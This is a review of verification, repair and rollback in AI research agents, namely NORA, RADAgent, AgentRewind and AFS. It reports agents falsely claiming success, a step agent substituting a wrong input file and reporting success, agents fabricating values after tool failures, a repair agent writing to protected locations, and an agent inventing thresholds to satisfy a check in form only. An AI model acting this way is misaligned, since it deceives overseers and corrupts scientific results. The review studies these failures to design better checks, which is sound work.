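
NORA (Night Owl Research Agent) handles whole projects in spatial data science, from the literature search to a draft paper. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built it on Claude Code. They count 21 skills in the main text of *NORA* but 19 in an appendix. The skills are written guidance that leaves the exact steps to the agent, so they constrain it much less than the microscope's typed tools do. In the appendix, they also propose a standard response to each of six classes of error.

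| Error class | Example | Prescribed response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | A file from an earlier step is absent | Halt and suggest which skill to run first |
| Tool unavailable | A tool server cannot be reached | Use a local alternative and log the loss of quality |
| Quality below threshold | The score is still too low after the last allowed round | Halt and save partial output with a list of gaps |
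| Corrupted state | A checkpoint has the wrong format | Delete it and start again |
| Resource limit | A file is too large to write | Split the output or write it another way |
| External timeout | An outside model does not answer | Retry once after a pause, then halt |

Zhou and colleagues also propose contracts that software can check. Each contract would require that a phase's input files exist before the phase begins and that the phase has produced its outputs when it ends. A failed check would halt the run with a diagnosis.

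A further proposal would make it visible when a fallback lowers quality. NORA normally sends work to an outside model for review. If that model is unavailable, a fresh copy of Claude can do the review, and as a last resort the agent can review its own work. The proposal would label these reviews high, medium and low quality, respectively. A later step could then request an extra round of review after a medium label.

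All three measures are recommendations. The appendix contrasts each with NORA's current state, in which skills handle errors case by case, check conditions informally and do not flag a loss of quality for later steps. The case studies are consistent with this: two of the three projects lacked the file of approved claims that the sample contract requires, but continued anyway, checking claims against experiment results instead.

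NORA has other working controls. A script runs before every tool call, blocks destructive commands such as forced deletion of whole folders, and logs the call. Another script saves the project's state when a session ends. Separate agents write and review, and the system pauses for human decisions at nine points. Zhou and colleagues removed some of these parts and saw worse behaviour, including experiments on invented data. They give no counts, so the size of each effect is unknown.

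The existing controls handled one obvious failure well. In a study of crime in Atlanta, NORA could not reach a data server. The data-download skill reported that the data were missing instead of substituting synthetic data, and the researcher supplied the official file.

Another study used NORA to estimate the height of ground floors in a New Jersey town from street-view images. NORA took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, and did not detect that many buildings were missing. It therefore missed about 80 usable images, and the gap affected every later statistic. The proposed contract would not have caught this, because the file existed, and the gap does not fit any of the six error classes. A check against the official property records would have been more useful.

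The quality labels would have a similar weakness, because they rank reviewers by type rather than measured accuracy. Six human experts rated the rigor of NORA's three reports at an average of 5.2 out of 10, while three language models rated it at 8.2, so an outside model's review may not deserve the label "high".

### What a narrow interface costs

A fixed list of tools covers only the operations that somebody anticipated. Lee, Jourdain and colleagues checked whether a simulation had settled by comparing its features at different times, using a ParaView filter that was not yet among their tools. A developer can wrap one more filter with little work, since the four existing tools for this kind of analysis took about 400 lines of Python. But an agent that cannot write code has to stop or use a poorer method, and new research often needs operations that nobody has wrapped.

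The best evidence for letting agents write code comes from scientific visualization. *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026) tested eight agents on 15 tasks. The general coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code completed 100% and 96% of the tasks, respectively, while two specialized systems, ChatVis and ParaView-MCP, completed between 45.0% and 50.7%. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026) also reports that coding agents beat most specialized systems in most of its task groups.

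These results also weaken Kitware's complaint that a generated script runs once and gives the model nothing to reason about. A coding agent can run a script, read the output and revise it. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that software agents performed similarly when they executed code as when they used other interfaces, but took 41.6% fewer steps.

The visualization comparison does not cleanly test code against fixed tools. ParaView-MCP uses fixed tools, but ChatVis writes scripts, so ChatVis's poor result is evidence against one script-writing system, not against fixed tools. Codex CLI completed every task, but completing a task does not mean getting it right, and its overall score was only 69.0. It also read about 775,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, while ChatVis read about 8,000.

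The case against free code is strongest where a program can run and still be wrong. In *Rules to Tools* (2026), agents wrote programs for 29 fluid-flow problems. On the first attempt, 16 programs failed to run, ten ran but gave inaccurate results, and three passed. Users who lack the expertise to write such a program will also struggle to check it. Free code can also vary more between attempts. *The Devil Is in the Interface* found that more structured interfaces made repeated attempts up to 4.7 times as consistent.

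Developers can combine the two approaches by letting a model write scripts that call typed functions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary tool calls on 309 general tasks. The scripts matched or beat ordinary calls in 11 of 14 models. Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points in the other three, all older models that formatted line breaks wrongly and so produced broken scripts. The test functions only recorded the requests, so when one call depended on another's result, the model worked out the missing value itself and carried on. In a scientific pipeline, this could introduce a silent error, so the script has to use the tool's real output.

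Another compromise leaves the agent free to write code but gives it better ways to plan or check its work. *SciVisAgentSkills* (2026) provides written skills for visualization software, while *Rules to Tools* provides executable checks. In 18 of 21 successful runs on one group of flow problems, the agent reduced a measured discrepancy after editing its program. The checks missed errors outside their scope. In one task, they all passed at the start even though other parts of the program needed repairs.

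How much a tool wrapper should restrict an agent depends on whether someone can undo the agent's mistakes. A strict interface suits a microscope, where a bad command may cause permanent damage, as long as the agent can't control the microscope any other way. Data analysis can allow more freedom because the agent can fix and rerun a faulty program if a check catches the error.

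## Verification and repair in RADAgent's genetics pipeline

Rerunning a faulty analysis helps only if a check catches the fault and the repair is correct. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both conditions in a 16-step genetics pipeline. A language model with 30 billion parameters carries out the steps. It is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the DNA data never leave the laboratory's own computer. Small models are less dependable over long tasks, so ordinary software decides whether each step has succeeded. The team also damaged files on purpose and reported several failures of its own system.

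### From raw DNA to a marker panel

The pipeline processes data from *RADseq* (restriction site-associated DNA sequencing). Enzymes cut an animal's DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs, and the laboratory reads only the stretches next to the cuts. This samples roughly the same small part of every animal's genome at low cost. Biologists then look for SNPs, positions where a single DNA letter differs between animals.

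Guo and colleagues used data from 476 red swamp crayfish in 19 populations, totalling about 101 gigabytes. The first eight steps trim the reads, sort them by animal, align them with a reference genome and list the variants in a VCF file, a text table with one row per variant. This raw table is rarely fit for analysis. The tutorial *W05 Calling SNPs* explains that some genotypes are based on too few reads, and some variants come from similar stretches in different parts of the genome. The last eight steps therefore filter the table to a panel of about one SNP per ten million letters.

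Most of these filters remove rows without changing the format, so the output still looks like a normal table even if a filter removes the wrong rows.

### How a step runs

Each step has a written procedure, a list of permitted tools and conditions that its output files must meet. The harness loads the model once for all 16 steps but starts each step with a fresh context. Under this *context isolation*, the agent for one step cannot see the logs or reasoning of earlier agents.

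Isolation is useful partly because genetics programs write long logs. In one run of the step that builds a catalogue of DNA stretches, the model's input reached 115,495 tokens, although the default limit is 32,768, and the harness had to discard older tool output 11 times. In a single shared conversation, such logs would take up space needed for later steps' instructions. A fresh context also keeps a mistaken belief from passing directly to the next agent, but errors in files can still reach later steps because the steps pass their results on as files.

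A step has four stages:

1. **Input check.** The agent confirms that the input files exist and the necessary programs are installed. It deletes partial output from earlier attempts and counts the input files to work out how many outputs to expect.
2. **Execution.** The agent runs a prepared script. The harness stops the model as soon as its request is complete, because otherwise the model could keep writing and invent the output itself.
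3. **The agent's own file check.** The agent looks for missing or empty files and for the tool's success message. Some steps also have quality thresholds. For example, at least 95% of reads must align with the reference genome.
4. **Independent file check.** After the agent has reported, ordinary code inspects the files again. Guo and colleagues call this code the on-disk verifier.

The expected count comes from the files on the disk, so the check misses any animal whose files never arrived there. If the files for ten crayfish never reached the computer, the expected and actual counts would both be 466, and the system would continue. Comparing the count with the laboratory's own sample list would reveal the gap.

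### Why the model's report is not enough

Agents often claim to have finished work that they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in simulated customer service. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. The tasks differ in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

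A second language model is a poor substitute for such a check. Advani tested five models as judges, and confident closing messages misled them even when they had the full task specification. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5, a newer model, can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. RADAgent has a similar structure, with one coordinating agent and a separate agent for each step.

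Tool calls can also return the wrong status. In the Galaxy Project's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (2026), agents reanalysed a published study of the fungus *Candida auris*, and some tool calls returned the status "success" even though the result contained an error message.

Over 16 runs of RADAgent, the verifier overrode the model 15 times, each time changing a reported failure to a success. In nine cases, the model had reported a failure although the output files passed the check. In the other six, it had finished the work but kept calling tools until it reached the limit of 200 calls. Without the verifier, the harness would have repeated these steps or stopped the run. Guo and colleagues estimate that the overrides saved 4.6 hours of computing.

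The overrides helped runs finish, but they are weak evidence that the results were right, because the verifier itself judged the files valid. An override can also suppress a justified warning. If the model reports a failure because the numbers look wrong, but the files are valid, the run continues. Guo and colleagues do not count how often the model reports success but the verifier rejects the files, which would be better evidence about silent errors.

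### What the file check misses

RADAgent's verifier performs *structural verification*, which tests whether a file exists, has content and follows the right format. *Numerical verification* tests whether the values in the file are correct.

In the *Candida* study, two models produced well-formed tables of real measurements, but for the wrong gene. The original researchers had labelled a gene called SCF1 as B9J08_001458, but a newer version of the genome uses different labels. The models guessed the new label by dropping a zero. The resulting label, B9J08_01458, belongs to another gene, so the models at first reported that SCF1 activity did not change, when in fact it fell sharply. Both models later corrected the mistake.

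Guo and colleagues tested the verifier by injecting six types of fault across the 16 steps. Of the 87 faults that applied, it caught 39, or 45%. Suppose each step is 95% reliable and repair works 80% of the time. Under the earlier formula for gated runs, 44% of finished runs would be right with no gate, 64% with a gate that catches 45% of errors, and 92% with one that catches 90%. In practice the verifier may catch fewer than 45% of errors, because poor decisions, such as an unsuitable filter setting, usually leave intact files.

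A second test injected five types of corruption into the VCF files from the later steps. It produced 9 true positives, 12 false positives, 2 false negatives and 12 true negatives. Guo and colleagues do not define a positive, and the two possible definitions lead to very different interpretations of these results.

| Count | If "positive" means flagged as faulty | If "positive" means accepted as valid |
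|---|---|---|
| 9 true positives | Faulty files caught | Sound files accepted |
| 12 false positives | Sound files rejected | Faulty files accepted |
| 2 false negatives | Faulty files accepted | Sound files rejected |
| 12 true negatives | Sound files accepted | Faulty files rejected |

Under the "flagged as faulty" definition, the verifier would have caught 9 of 11 faulty files but rejected half of the sound ones. That many false alarms would make the pipeline almost unusable, and Guo and colleagues mention no such problem. Under the "accepted as valid" definition, it would have caught 12 of 24 faulty files, which is close to the 45% in the larger test. The 12 it missed would also match the 12 "structurally valid but numerically wrong" files that the paper mentions next.

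"Accepted as valid" is therefore the more likely meaning, but it doesn't fully fit the paper's account. Guo and colleagues say that the verifier passed some files that were cut off mid-line or had the wrong format, both structural faults. They also don't explain why the verifier would reject two sound files.

They report a precision of 0.43, which on this definition means only 9 of the 21 accepted files were sound. The figure is low largely because most files in the test were faulty. If 95% of files were sound, as might happen in ordinary use, about 97% of accepted files would be sound at the same acceptance rates, only slightly more than the 95% with no check.

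### What reference files add

To check numerical results, Guo and colleagues compare each step's new output with a stored reference file, outside the normal run. These comparisons caught all 12 numerically wrong files.

Comparing output with a reference file works only if a correct run gives the same output each time. RADAgent's prepared scripts and fixed settings make this plausible. In the Galaxy Project test, two runs that used the same unmodified workflows and settings produced identical result tables. Agents that choose their own methods are much less consistent. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) had an agent repeat bioinformatics tasks four times each. The results of two runs overlapped by 0.43 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. For such an agent, a mismatch with a reference file would be weak evidence of an error, because two defensible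 analyses can also differ.

A reference file also exists only for data that somebody has already analysed, so the crayfish files can show whether the pipeline still works after a change of model or software, but not whether its results for a new species are right. A reference also repeats any weakness in the original analysis. For example, step 9 removes SNPs whose genotype proportions depart from those expected under random mating, at a threshold of p < 0.001. One crayfish population has only two animals, and an exact test on two animals can never give a p-value below one third. If the step tests each population separately, this one can never trigger the filter, and the output would still match the reference.

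New data therefore need other checks. A laboratory can sequence a few animals twice and see whether the pipeline assigns them the same genotypes. *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that compares results across the stages of a sequencing pipeline. The paper reports that the agent finds samples that pass every separate check but are implausible as a whole. For instance, a sample might have good reads that align well, but so many mixed genotypes that it probably contains DNA from two animals. The system also records what each filter removes, so that a person can inspect the losses.

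### Four levels of recovery

When a check fails, RADAgent has four possible responses, which escalate from a small fix to a separate repair agent:

1. The step's own agent fixes the problem, for example by restoring a script's permission to run.
2. The agent runs the script again.
3. The harness restarts the whole step once, from a clean state and not from a saved checkpoint.
4. The harness calls the repair agent.

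The repair agent reads the failed step's instructions and logs, and checks the available disk space and memory. It diagnoses the fault from this evidence instead of looking up a stored rule. It must assign the fault to one of six classes and state how confident it is.

| Fault class | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A program is missing or lacks permission | Restore the permission, create a folder or correct a path |
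| Resources | The disk or memory is full | None listed |
| Dependency | A file from an earlier step is missing | Remove corrupt output and rerun |
| Data | A VCF file is corrupt or cut short | Remove corrupt output and rerun |
| Script | The script has a syntax error | Repair or regenerate the script |
| Tool | A program crashes or has the wrong version | Change a setting or switch to another tool |

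The agent considers the mildest repair first and may apply only one per call. It then repeats the step's checks and reports either that it applied a fix or that the fault is unfixable. Limiting each call to one repair makes the result easier to interpret, because if an agent changes three things and the step passes, nobody knows which change solved the problem or whether the other two did harm.

The raw DNA reads, the reference genome, the project's metadata and everything outside the project folder are off limits. A laboratory that lost its only copy of the raw reads would have to sequence the animals again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and 44% involved writing to files, such as replacing real content with generated data. Harm reached beyond the project in 42% of the reports.

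These rules protect the inputs better than the analysis. All six fault classes concern whether the software runs, so none covers an unsuitable filter setting. The permitted repairs also include editing parameters. Guo and colleagues note that filter settings can substantially change the conclusions of a RADseq study, so a repair that makes a step pass could also change the scientific result.

### Five injected faults

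To test recovery, Guo and colleagues injected five faults with the verifier switched off.

| Injected fault | Expected response | Actual response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file, backup available | Repair agent | Repair agent fixed it | Valid output |
| Missing file, no backup | Repair agent | Five retries, no call to the repair agent | Ran out of time |
| Syntax error in a script | Repair agent | The step's agent repaired it | Valid output |
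| Leftover file from an earlier run | The step's agent | The step's agent removed it | Valid output |
| Corrupt VCF file | Repair agent | The step's agent used the wrong file instead | Reported success with invalid output |

The corrupt VCF led to a *false recovery*, a repair that removes the sign of failure without restoring the right result. The verifier might well have missed the error even if it had been on, because a different VCF file can be well formed.

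Other agents behave similarly. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not use a requested document, switched to another local file and presented its numbers as if they came from the original. Fa and colleagues tested an agent with corrupted input on ten bioinformatics tasks, with only one such trial per task. The agent noticed the corruption in seven tasks but carried on anyway in at least four of them, sometimes by downloading other reference data or switching to a different analysis.

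A checksum would catch the substitution in RADAgent. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The harness could record the checksum when one step finishes and require the next step to read a file with the same checksum. That would expose both the corruption and the replacement, even though nobody knows the correct values in advance.

Clearer instructions might also help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. They mostly did this when the tool's reply did not signal the failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure status for the agent to report cut the rate about tenfold. RADAgent's agents already have a failure status, but they could also be told explicitly never to replace an input file.

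When a file was missing and had no backup, the harness retried the step five times and never escalated to the repair agent, although the design allows only one restart before the repair agent takes over. This wasted time but did not produce a wrong result, so it was less harmful than the false recovery. It would have been better to regenerate the file from the previous step, or to stop and report which file was missing.

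The test also shows that the strictest rules apply too late in recovery. Guo and colleagues limit the repair agent to one fix and bar it from protected files, but only one of the five faults reached it. The agents for individual steps handled three others. According to the paper, these agents lack the repair agent's write access, but in the test one of them repaired a script and another replaced an input. The rule against substituting files therefore has to apply from the first level of recovery.

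### Nine calls to the repair agent

Guo and colleagues also reviewed all nine past calls to the repair agent. The agent reported a fix in six and declared the other three, which all involved missing dependencies, unfixable. Five of the six fixes passed the step's checks afterwards, and the table has no result for the other. Of the six, five were repairs of the mildest type, such as removing an old file, and one repaired a script.

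A success rate of six in nine understates the agent's usefulness, because declaring a fault unfixable can be the right outcome. But the five passes were determined by the step's own checks, which are mostly structural.

The agent did not always follow its limits. Only four of the six fixes strictly complied with the single-repair rule. In two of the unfixable cases, both from early development, the agent tried to write to protected locations. One attempt was to rebuild an index in the reference genome's folder, and the other was to write a population list into a separate copy of the project. Neither affected the main data. Guo and colleagues responded by narrowing the agent's tool permissions, which is safer than relying on written instructions if the software enforces the permissions. An agent that can run arbitrary shell commands may still be able to change files without a dedicated editing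 tool.

### How reliable the automation is

Guo and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that RADAgent reliably automates the whole workflow. Sixteen complete runs would need at least 256 step executions, but the logs contain 169, so at most ten runs can have covered every step. Some of the others may have been deliberate partial tests. The paper does not report how many runs finished or compare the final SNP panel with one an expert prepared from the same data.

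It also lacks a comparison with ordinary workflow software. The community project nf-core offers a RADseq pipeline that covers variant calling, the first half of RADAgent's work. It runs on the workflow engine Nextflow and packages each program in a container with the software it needs. Containers prevent many of the faults that RADAgent repairs, such as a missing program.

A conventional engine would also avoid several problems that the language model introduces. In all 15 overrides, the model had finished its work but reported failure or didn't stop. The harness also interrupted the model 14 times because it kept repeating the same tool call. Twelve interruptions ended the loop, but only eight of those steps then succeeded. The agent's advantage is that it can diagnose unexpected faults, but the five injected faults are too few to show whether this outweighs the errors it adds.

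A newer model might reduce those errors. *Evaluating open LLMs for agentic analysis orchestration in a typical biomedical lab* tested open models on following variant-calling plans written by Claude Opus. One 27-billion-parameter model matched Opus in all 36 conditions of an error-injection test. This suggests a small model can carry out a well-specified genetics procedure about as well as a much stronger one. A newer model would not improve RADAgent's verifier, which would still accept a well-formed file with the wrong contents.

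## Returning to an earlier state with AgentRewind

Most repairs work forward from the current state of a run, which may already be too damaged to fix. If an analysis has overwritten its only copy of the cleaned data, rerunning the last step will not restore it. *Rollback* returns the run to a saved state from before the damage. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback system for agents, tested mainly on 82 long engineering tasks.

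### How a rewind works

AgentRewind sits between the agent and its working folder. Before each model response, it saves a checkpoint of the model's context and the files in the folder. It stores these checkpoints outside the folder.

Suppose an agent is analysing a year of hourly river temperatures:

1. The agent removes faulty readings and saves the rest in a file of cleaned data.
2. It runs a script that averages the readings by day. The script writes the averages over its input, so the cleaned hourly readings are gone.
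3. The agent submits a report. A checker outside the agent rejects it because the daily maximum temperatures are wrong.
4. The agent decides that it cannot fix this from where it is and asks for a list of checkpoints. Each entry summarizes what the model wrote, which tools it used and which files changed.
5. The agent picks the checkpoint just before the averaging. It also writes a note for its restored self, saying that the script overwrites its input and the averages need a new file.
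6. The system stops the run, restores the files and the context, and adds the note to the context.
7. The agent runs the script again with a different output file and continues from there.

The system uses its log to restore the steps before the checkpoint, so it does not repeat the cleaning. The note is the only record of the failed attempt that stays in the context. If the agent rewinds again, it receives the notes from every earlier attempt.

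The agent decides when to rewind and how far. After each rejected submission, the feedback prompts it to choose between repairing the current work and rewinding, but the agent can also rewind at any other time.

One test run resembled this example. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and catalogue image files. Six files were broken on purpose and had to stay unchanged, but the agent ran the cataloguing script with a wrong setting that replaced them with valid images. It then rewound to just before the cataloguing, which restored the six files and kept the finished repairs. From there it met all ten requirements. An agent without rewind made the same mistake and could not recreate the original files. Another agent started from scratch after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the repairs, and none of its 26 restarts succeeded.

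### Results on long engineering tasks

Zhuang and colleagues built their benchmark, MettleBench, by rewriting tasks from five existing engineering benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements and describes the first one that fails. The run ends when every requirement passes, or when the same requirement is the first to fail in five submissions in a row. Runs have no limit on time or tokens.

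The team compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. In "Continue", the agent keeps working from the current state. "Restart" restores the original files after each failure and gives the agent a record of the checker's earlier feedback. "Safety review" works like Continue, but a small second model can block any action it classifies as unsafe.

| Strategy | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
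|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, restarting from scratch (Restart) achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain over Continue. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from escaping a damaged state, and choosing which earlier state to return to adds about ten percentage points. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over Restart in tasks solved was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

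Safety review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, probably because it blocked actions the tasks required. Such false alarms also make a strict gate on every step risky.

The fairest comparison started from 50 runs that had already failed under Continue. The team gave one copy of each failed state to an agent with rewind and another to an agent without it. The agents with rewind solved 15 of the 50 tasks, and the others solved 4. The remaining 35 tasks stayed unsolved in the rewind group even though its agents could rewind without limit.

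AgentRewind also raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points in all three harnesses the team tried. But the team tested rewind on only two models, which are from the same family and are now well behind the best models.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of them and Continue 78.7%, a difference of four tasks. AgentRewind had about a fifth fewer failures than Continue, compared with two thirds fewer on MettleBench. MettleBench probably favours rewind, because its tasks involve many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo.

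Zhuang and colleagues report the number of model and tool events per run, but not how many tokens, how much money or how much storage each run used. AgentRewind saves the changed files after every event, which could take up a lot of storage in a pipeline such as RADAgent's, with its 101 gigabytes of genetic data.

### Why a partial rewind can do harm

An ablation with GPT-5.4 removed one part of the system at a time.

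| Version | Tasks solved, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 72 |
| Files and note, but no restored context | 54 |
| No rewind at all (Continue) | 51 |
| Files and context, but no note | 42 |
| Context and note, but no restored files | 36 |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than never rewinding. In the river example, the agent's context would describe a file of hourly readings when the file held daily averages.

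Leaving out the note was also worse than Continue. Without the note, the restored agent has no sign that anything went wrong, so it is likely to make the same choice again. This was especially likely in the experiment because the model ran at a setting where it nearly always picks the most probable next word. A harness that restores a checkpoint and tries again without a note may therefore do worse than one that lets the agent continue.

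### How closely the tasks resemble science

MettleBench tasks resemble scientific pipelines in some ways. Each has at least four stages that must run in order, later results have to quote values from earlier ones, and one careless command can destroy a source file that a later stage needs.

The main difference is the checker, which tests the agent's work against known criteria for a correct result and reports what is wrong, whereas researchers often have no correct answer to compare with. RADAgent's file check caught only 45% of injected faults, so an agent relying on it would have no prompt to rewind after the other 55%. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on outside validation to detect a stalled run.

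### When going back does not help

Rollback cannot help with an undetected error, and it discards more work the later the error is found. AgentRewind discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including sound results unrelated to the error. *EBSDmagus* (2026) describes a more selective method for simulations of electron diffraction. The software uses the workflow engine Snakemake, keeps the earlier results that passed their checks, and resets only the failed branch. This works because Snakemake tracks which results depend on which, but an agent that improvises its steps may leave no record of those dependencies.

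The plan that the checkpoint restores can also be wrong. This is the main reason Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. AgentRewind lets the agent go back to before it made the plan, with a note that can include a warning against making the same plan again. But the agent writes the note, so the note may contain a wrong diagnosis. Rewinding also cannot correct a task description that was wrong from the start.

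A rewind does not undo effects outside the working folder, such as submitting a cluster job or using up a chemical sample. The restored context may even describe the sample as still available. Restoring the agent's state may therefore be enough even less often in a laboratory than in the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, none of which had lasting effects on outside systems.

### Submitting the same job twice

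Large computations usually run on a shared cluster, where a scheduler such as Slurm queues the jobs. A job keeps running after the program that submitted it stops. If an agent submits a simulation and then rewinds to before the submission, the job no longer appears in its context unless the note records it. The agent may then submit the simulation again. This wastes computing time, and if both jobs write to the same files, they can corrupt the result without warning.

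*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with simulated bank transfers in which all ten agents restored from a checkpoint paid twice, while none of the ten agents that were not restored did.

Duplicates also occur without a rewind, when a request times out and the agent cannot tell whether it took effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and software deployment. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before trying again and caused duplicates in only 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the models repeated the request and caused duplicates in 56% of cases. Agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

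Waiting longer before checking reliably prevents duplicates only if the longest possible delay is known. When delays lasted up to two hours and the software waited one hour before checking, duplicates still occurred in 16% of cases.

The usual remedy is to write down the intended action before taking it. For a cluster job, this could work as follows:

1. The harness gives the job a unique identifier and records it together with the job's inputs.
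2. It submits the job with the identifier attached.
3. When the scheduler replies, the harness adds the scheduler's job number to the record.
4. After a crash or a rewind, the harness reads the record before the agent does anything else. If there is a job number, the harness follows that job. If there is none, it searches the scheduler for the identifier.

The record has to stay outside the folder that a rewind restores. Otherwise AgentRewind would delete it along with every other file created since the checkpoint.

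Even with a record, the search can miss a submission that has not yet arrived. The safest solution is a service that accepts each identifier only once, so that a repeated request has no effect. When Li added this feature to every action that could cause a duplicate, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the identifier on the first attempt or invented a new one for the second. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original identifier caused a duplicate. Having the harness create and store the identifier is therefore safer than leaving this to the model.

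Slurm accepts two jobs with the same name, so a name alone does not prevent duplicates. If the harness cannot tell whether a job exists, it should ask a person. *HPC-vQPU* (2026), on software that gives users access to quantum processors through a supercomputing centre, reports a small test of this approach. The researchers stopped the controlling agent while three tasks were running. The system did not resubmit the tasks automatically, because the originals might still have produced results. After an administrator requeued each task once, all three finished.

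Scientific agents differ in what they record about their cluster jobs. The chemistry agent in *Magnolia* (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026) logs each submission and registers every run in a lasting history. The agent in *TSAgent* (2026), which searches for the transition states of chemical reactions, saves its state after each submission, so a crash between the two steps could leave a job running that the restarted agent has no record of. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system for running research jobs on clusters but does not specify how it handles duplicate submissions.

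### Saved research states in AgentR

Resuming an interrupted run is easier than rewinding one, because there is usually no bad work to undo. In *IRIS*, Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) killed and then resumed four runs of a materials-science workflow, and all four matched uninterrupted runs.

AgentR, the literature-review system by Samanta and colleagues, is also designed to resume after failures. It saves a structured description of the research question, the search queries and the assessment of each paper in a database. If the query stage fails, the next attempt starts from the saved description instead of repeating the first stage. The system retries temporary failures up to three times, and users can resume failed jobs later.

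The tests provide little evidence of how well this works. The 99.2% completion rate covers 130 background jobs from development, of which 58 only sent emails. All 72 jobs that used a language model finished, and the one failure was an email. Samanta and colleagues injected no faults and do not report how many jobs needed a retry, so the completion rate may be high because little went wrong. They also calculated the performance of the simpler comparison systems instead of running them.

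If the job queue loses its data, AgentR is supposed to rebuild the missing jobs from the database, but the current version does not restore all the information those jobs need.

AgentR's resume function also works only on jobs the system has marked as failed. If the first stage produces a wrong description of the research question without raising an error, resuming a later job reuses that description.

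## Why the AFS platform removed its after-the-run quality check

Detecting an error helps little if the agent can no longer act on it. An earlier version of AFS (Agent for Science), a platform for research projects that last tens of hours, checked each run after it had ended and decided whether the run counted. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon team, 2026) reports that the developers removed this layer because agents seldom recovered from a failed check.

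An AFS project consists of dozens of runs. In each run, an agent does one kind of work, such as planning, running an experiment or writing the paper, and then stops. Another agent, the orchestrator, reads the results and chooses the next step. A person is present for only a few minutes every few hours, so the software usually has to decide whether a result is good enough to build on.

### Recovery after a failed check

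The developers searched 324 transcripts of their own projects and found 87 cases where a particular check failed on a particular step. The agents later corrected the problem in 11 cases (13%), and in the other 76 the check never passed again. The writing step ran 17 times under this system without completing once. In one project, the harness blocked 23 attempts to restart a step, 15 for writing and 8 for preparing figures, always because a check had failed four times in a row.

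These figures show that recovery was rare, but not that the checks were wrong. Some of the 17 writing runs may have deserved to fail, because a paper with unsupported claims should not pass. The IdeaHorizon team does not report how many of the rejected outputs were sound, or how many bad outputs passed.

In the earlier formula for gated runs, the 13% is a rough estimate of r, the share of detected errors that the agents repair. It doesn't measure c, the share of errors that the gate catches. Suppose a run has fifty steps, each 95% reliable, and a gate that catches 90% of errors. Cutting the repair rate from 80% to 13% reduces the share of runs that finish from 64% to 14%, but about 77% of finished runs are correct in both cases. A check therefore wastes a lot of work when agents can repair few of the errors it detects, but it can still keep bad results from being used.

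### Three faults in the checks

Some of the old checks relied on *self-certification*, meaning they read a report the agent had written about its own work. Such a check tests whether the agent claims success, not whether the work is good. The evaluation agents in Trehan and Chopra's projects had a similar weakness.

Other checks used a numeric threshold instead of judgment. One ended a run if the paper cited fewer than five claims from the project's knowledge base.

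The remaining fault was that the checks ran too late. One tested whether a dangerous command was authorized, but only after the agent had run it, when ending the run could not undo its effects. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes checks on finished runs as useful for audits but unable to prevent harm during the run. A dangerous command needs a check before it runs, so even a gate between steps would come too late.

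Only the authorization check failed because it came late. An agent's report on itself is as unreliable halfway through a run as it is at the end, and a citation quota is a poor measure of quality at any point.

### Gates satisfied in form only

An agent could meet the citation quota by scattering five references through the text, whether or not they supported its claims. A short, focused paper with three good references would fail.

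Another gate required a numerical threshold that would count against a hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model invented two: a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis, and a gap of 20 years would refute it. The numbers had no basis but fit the required form. This gate examined the plan before the agent had collected any evidence, so running the check earlier would not have helped.

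A plan in AFS can now commit to either a numerical threshold, with a record of where the number came from, or a claim the evidence can settle, such as "the evidence distinguishes between three competing explanations." This removes the pressure to invent a number. But a model can also invent a justification for a number, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the justification is sound. For citations, software now checks that each cited claim exists, and the reviewer judges whether it is relevant.

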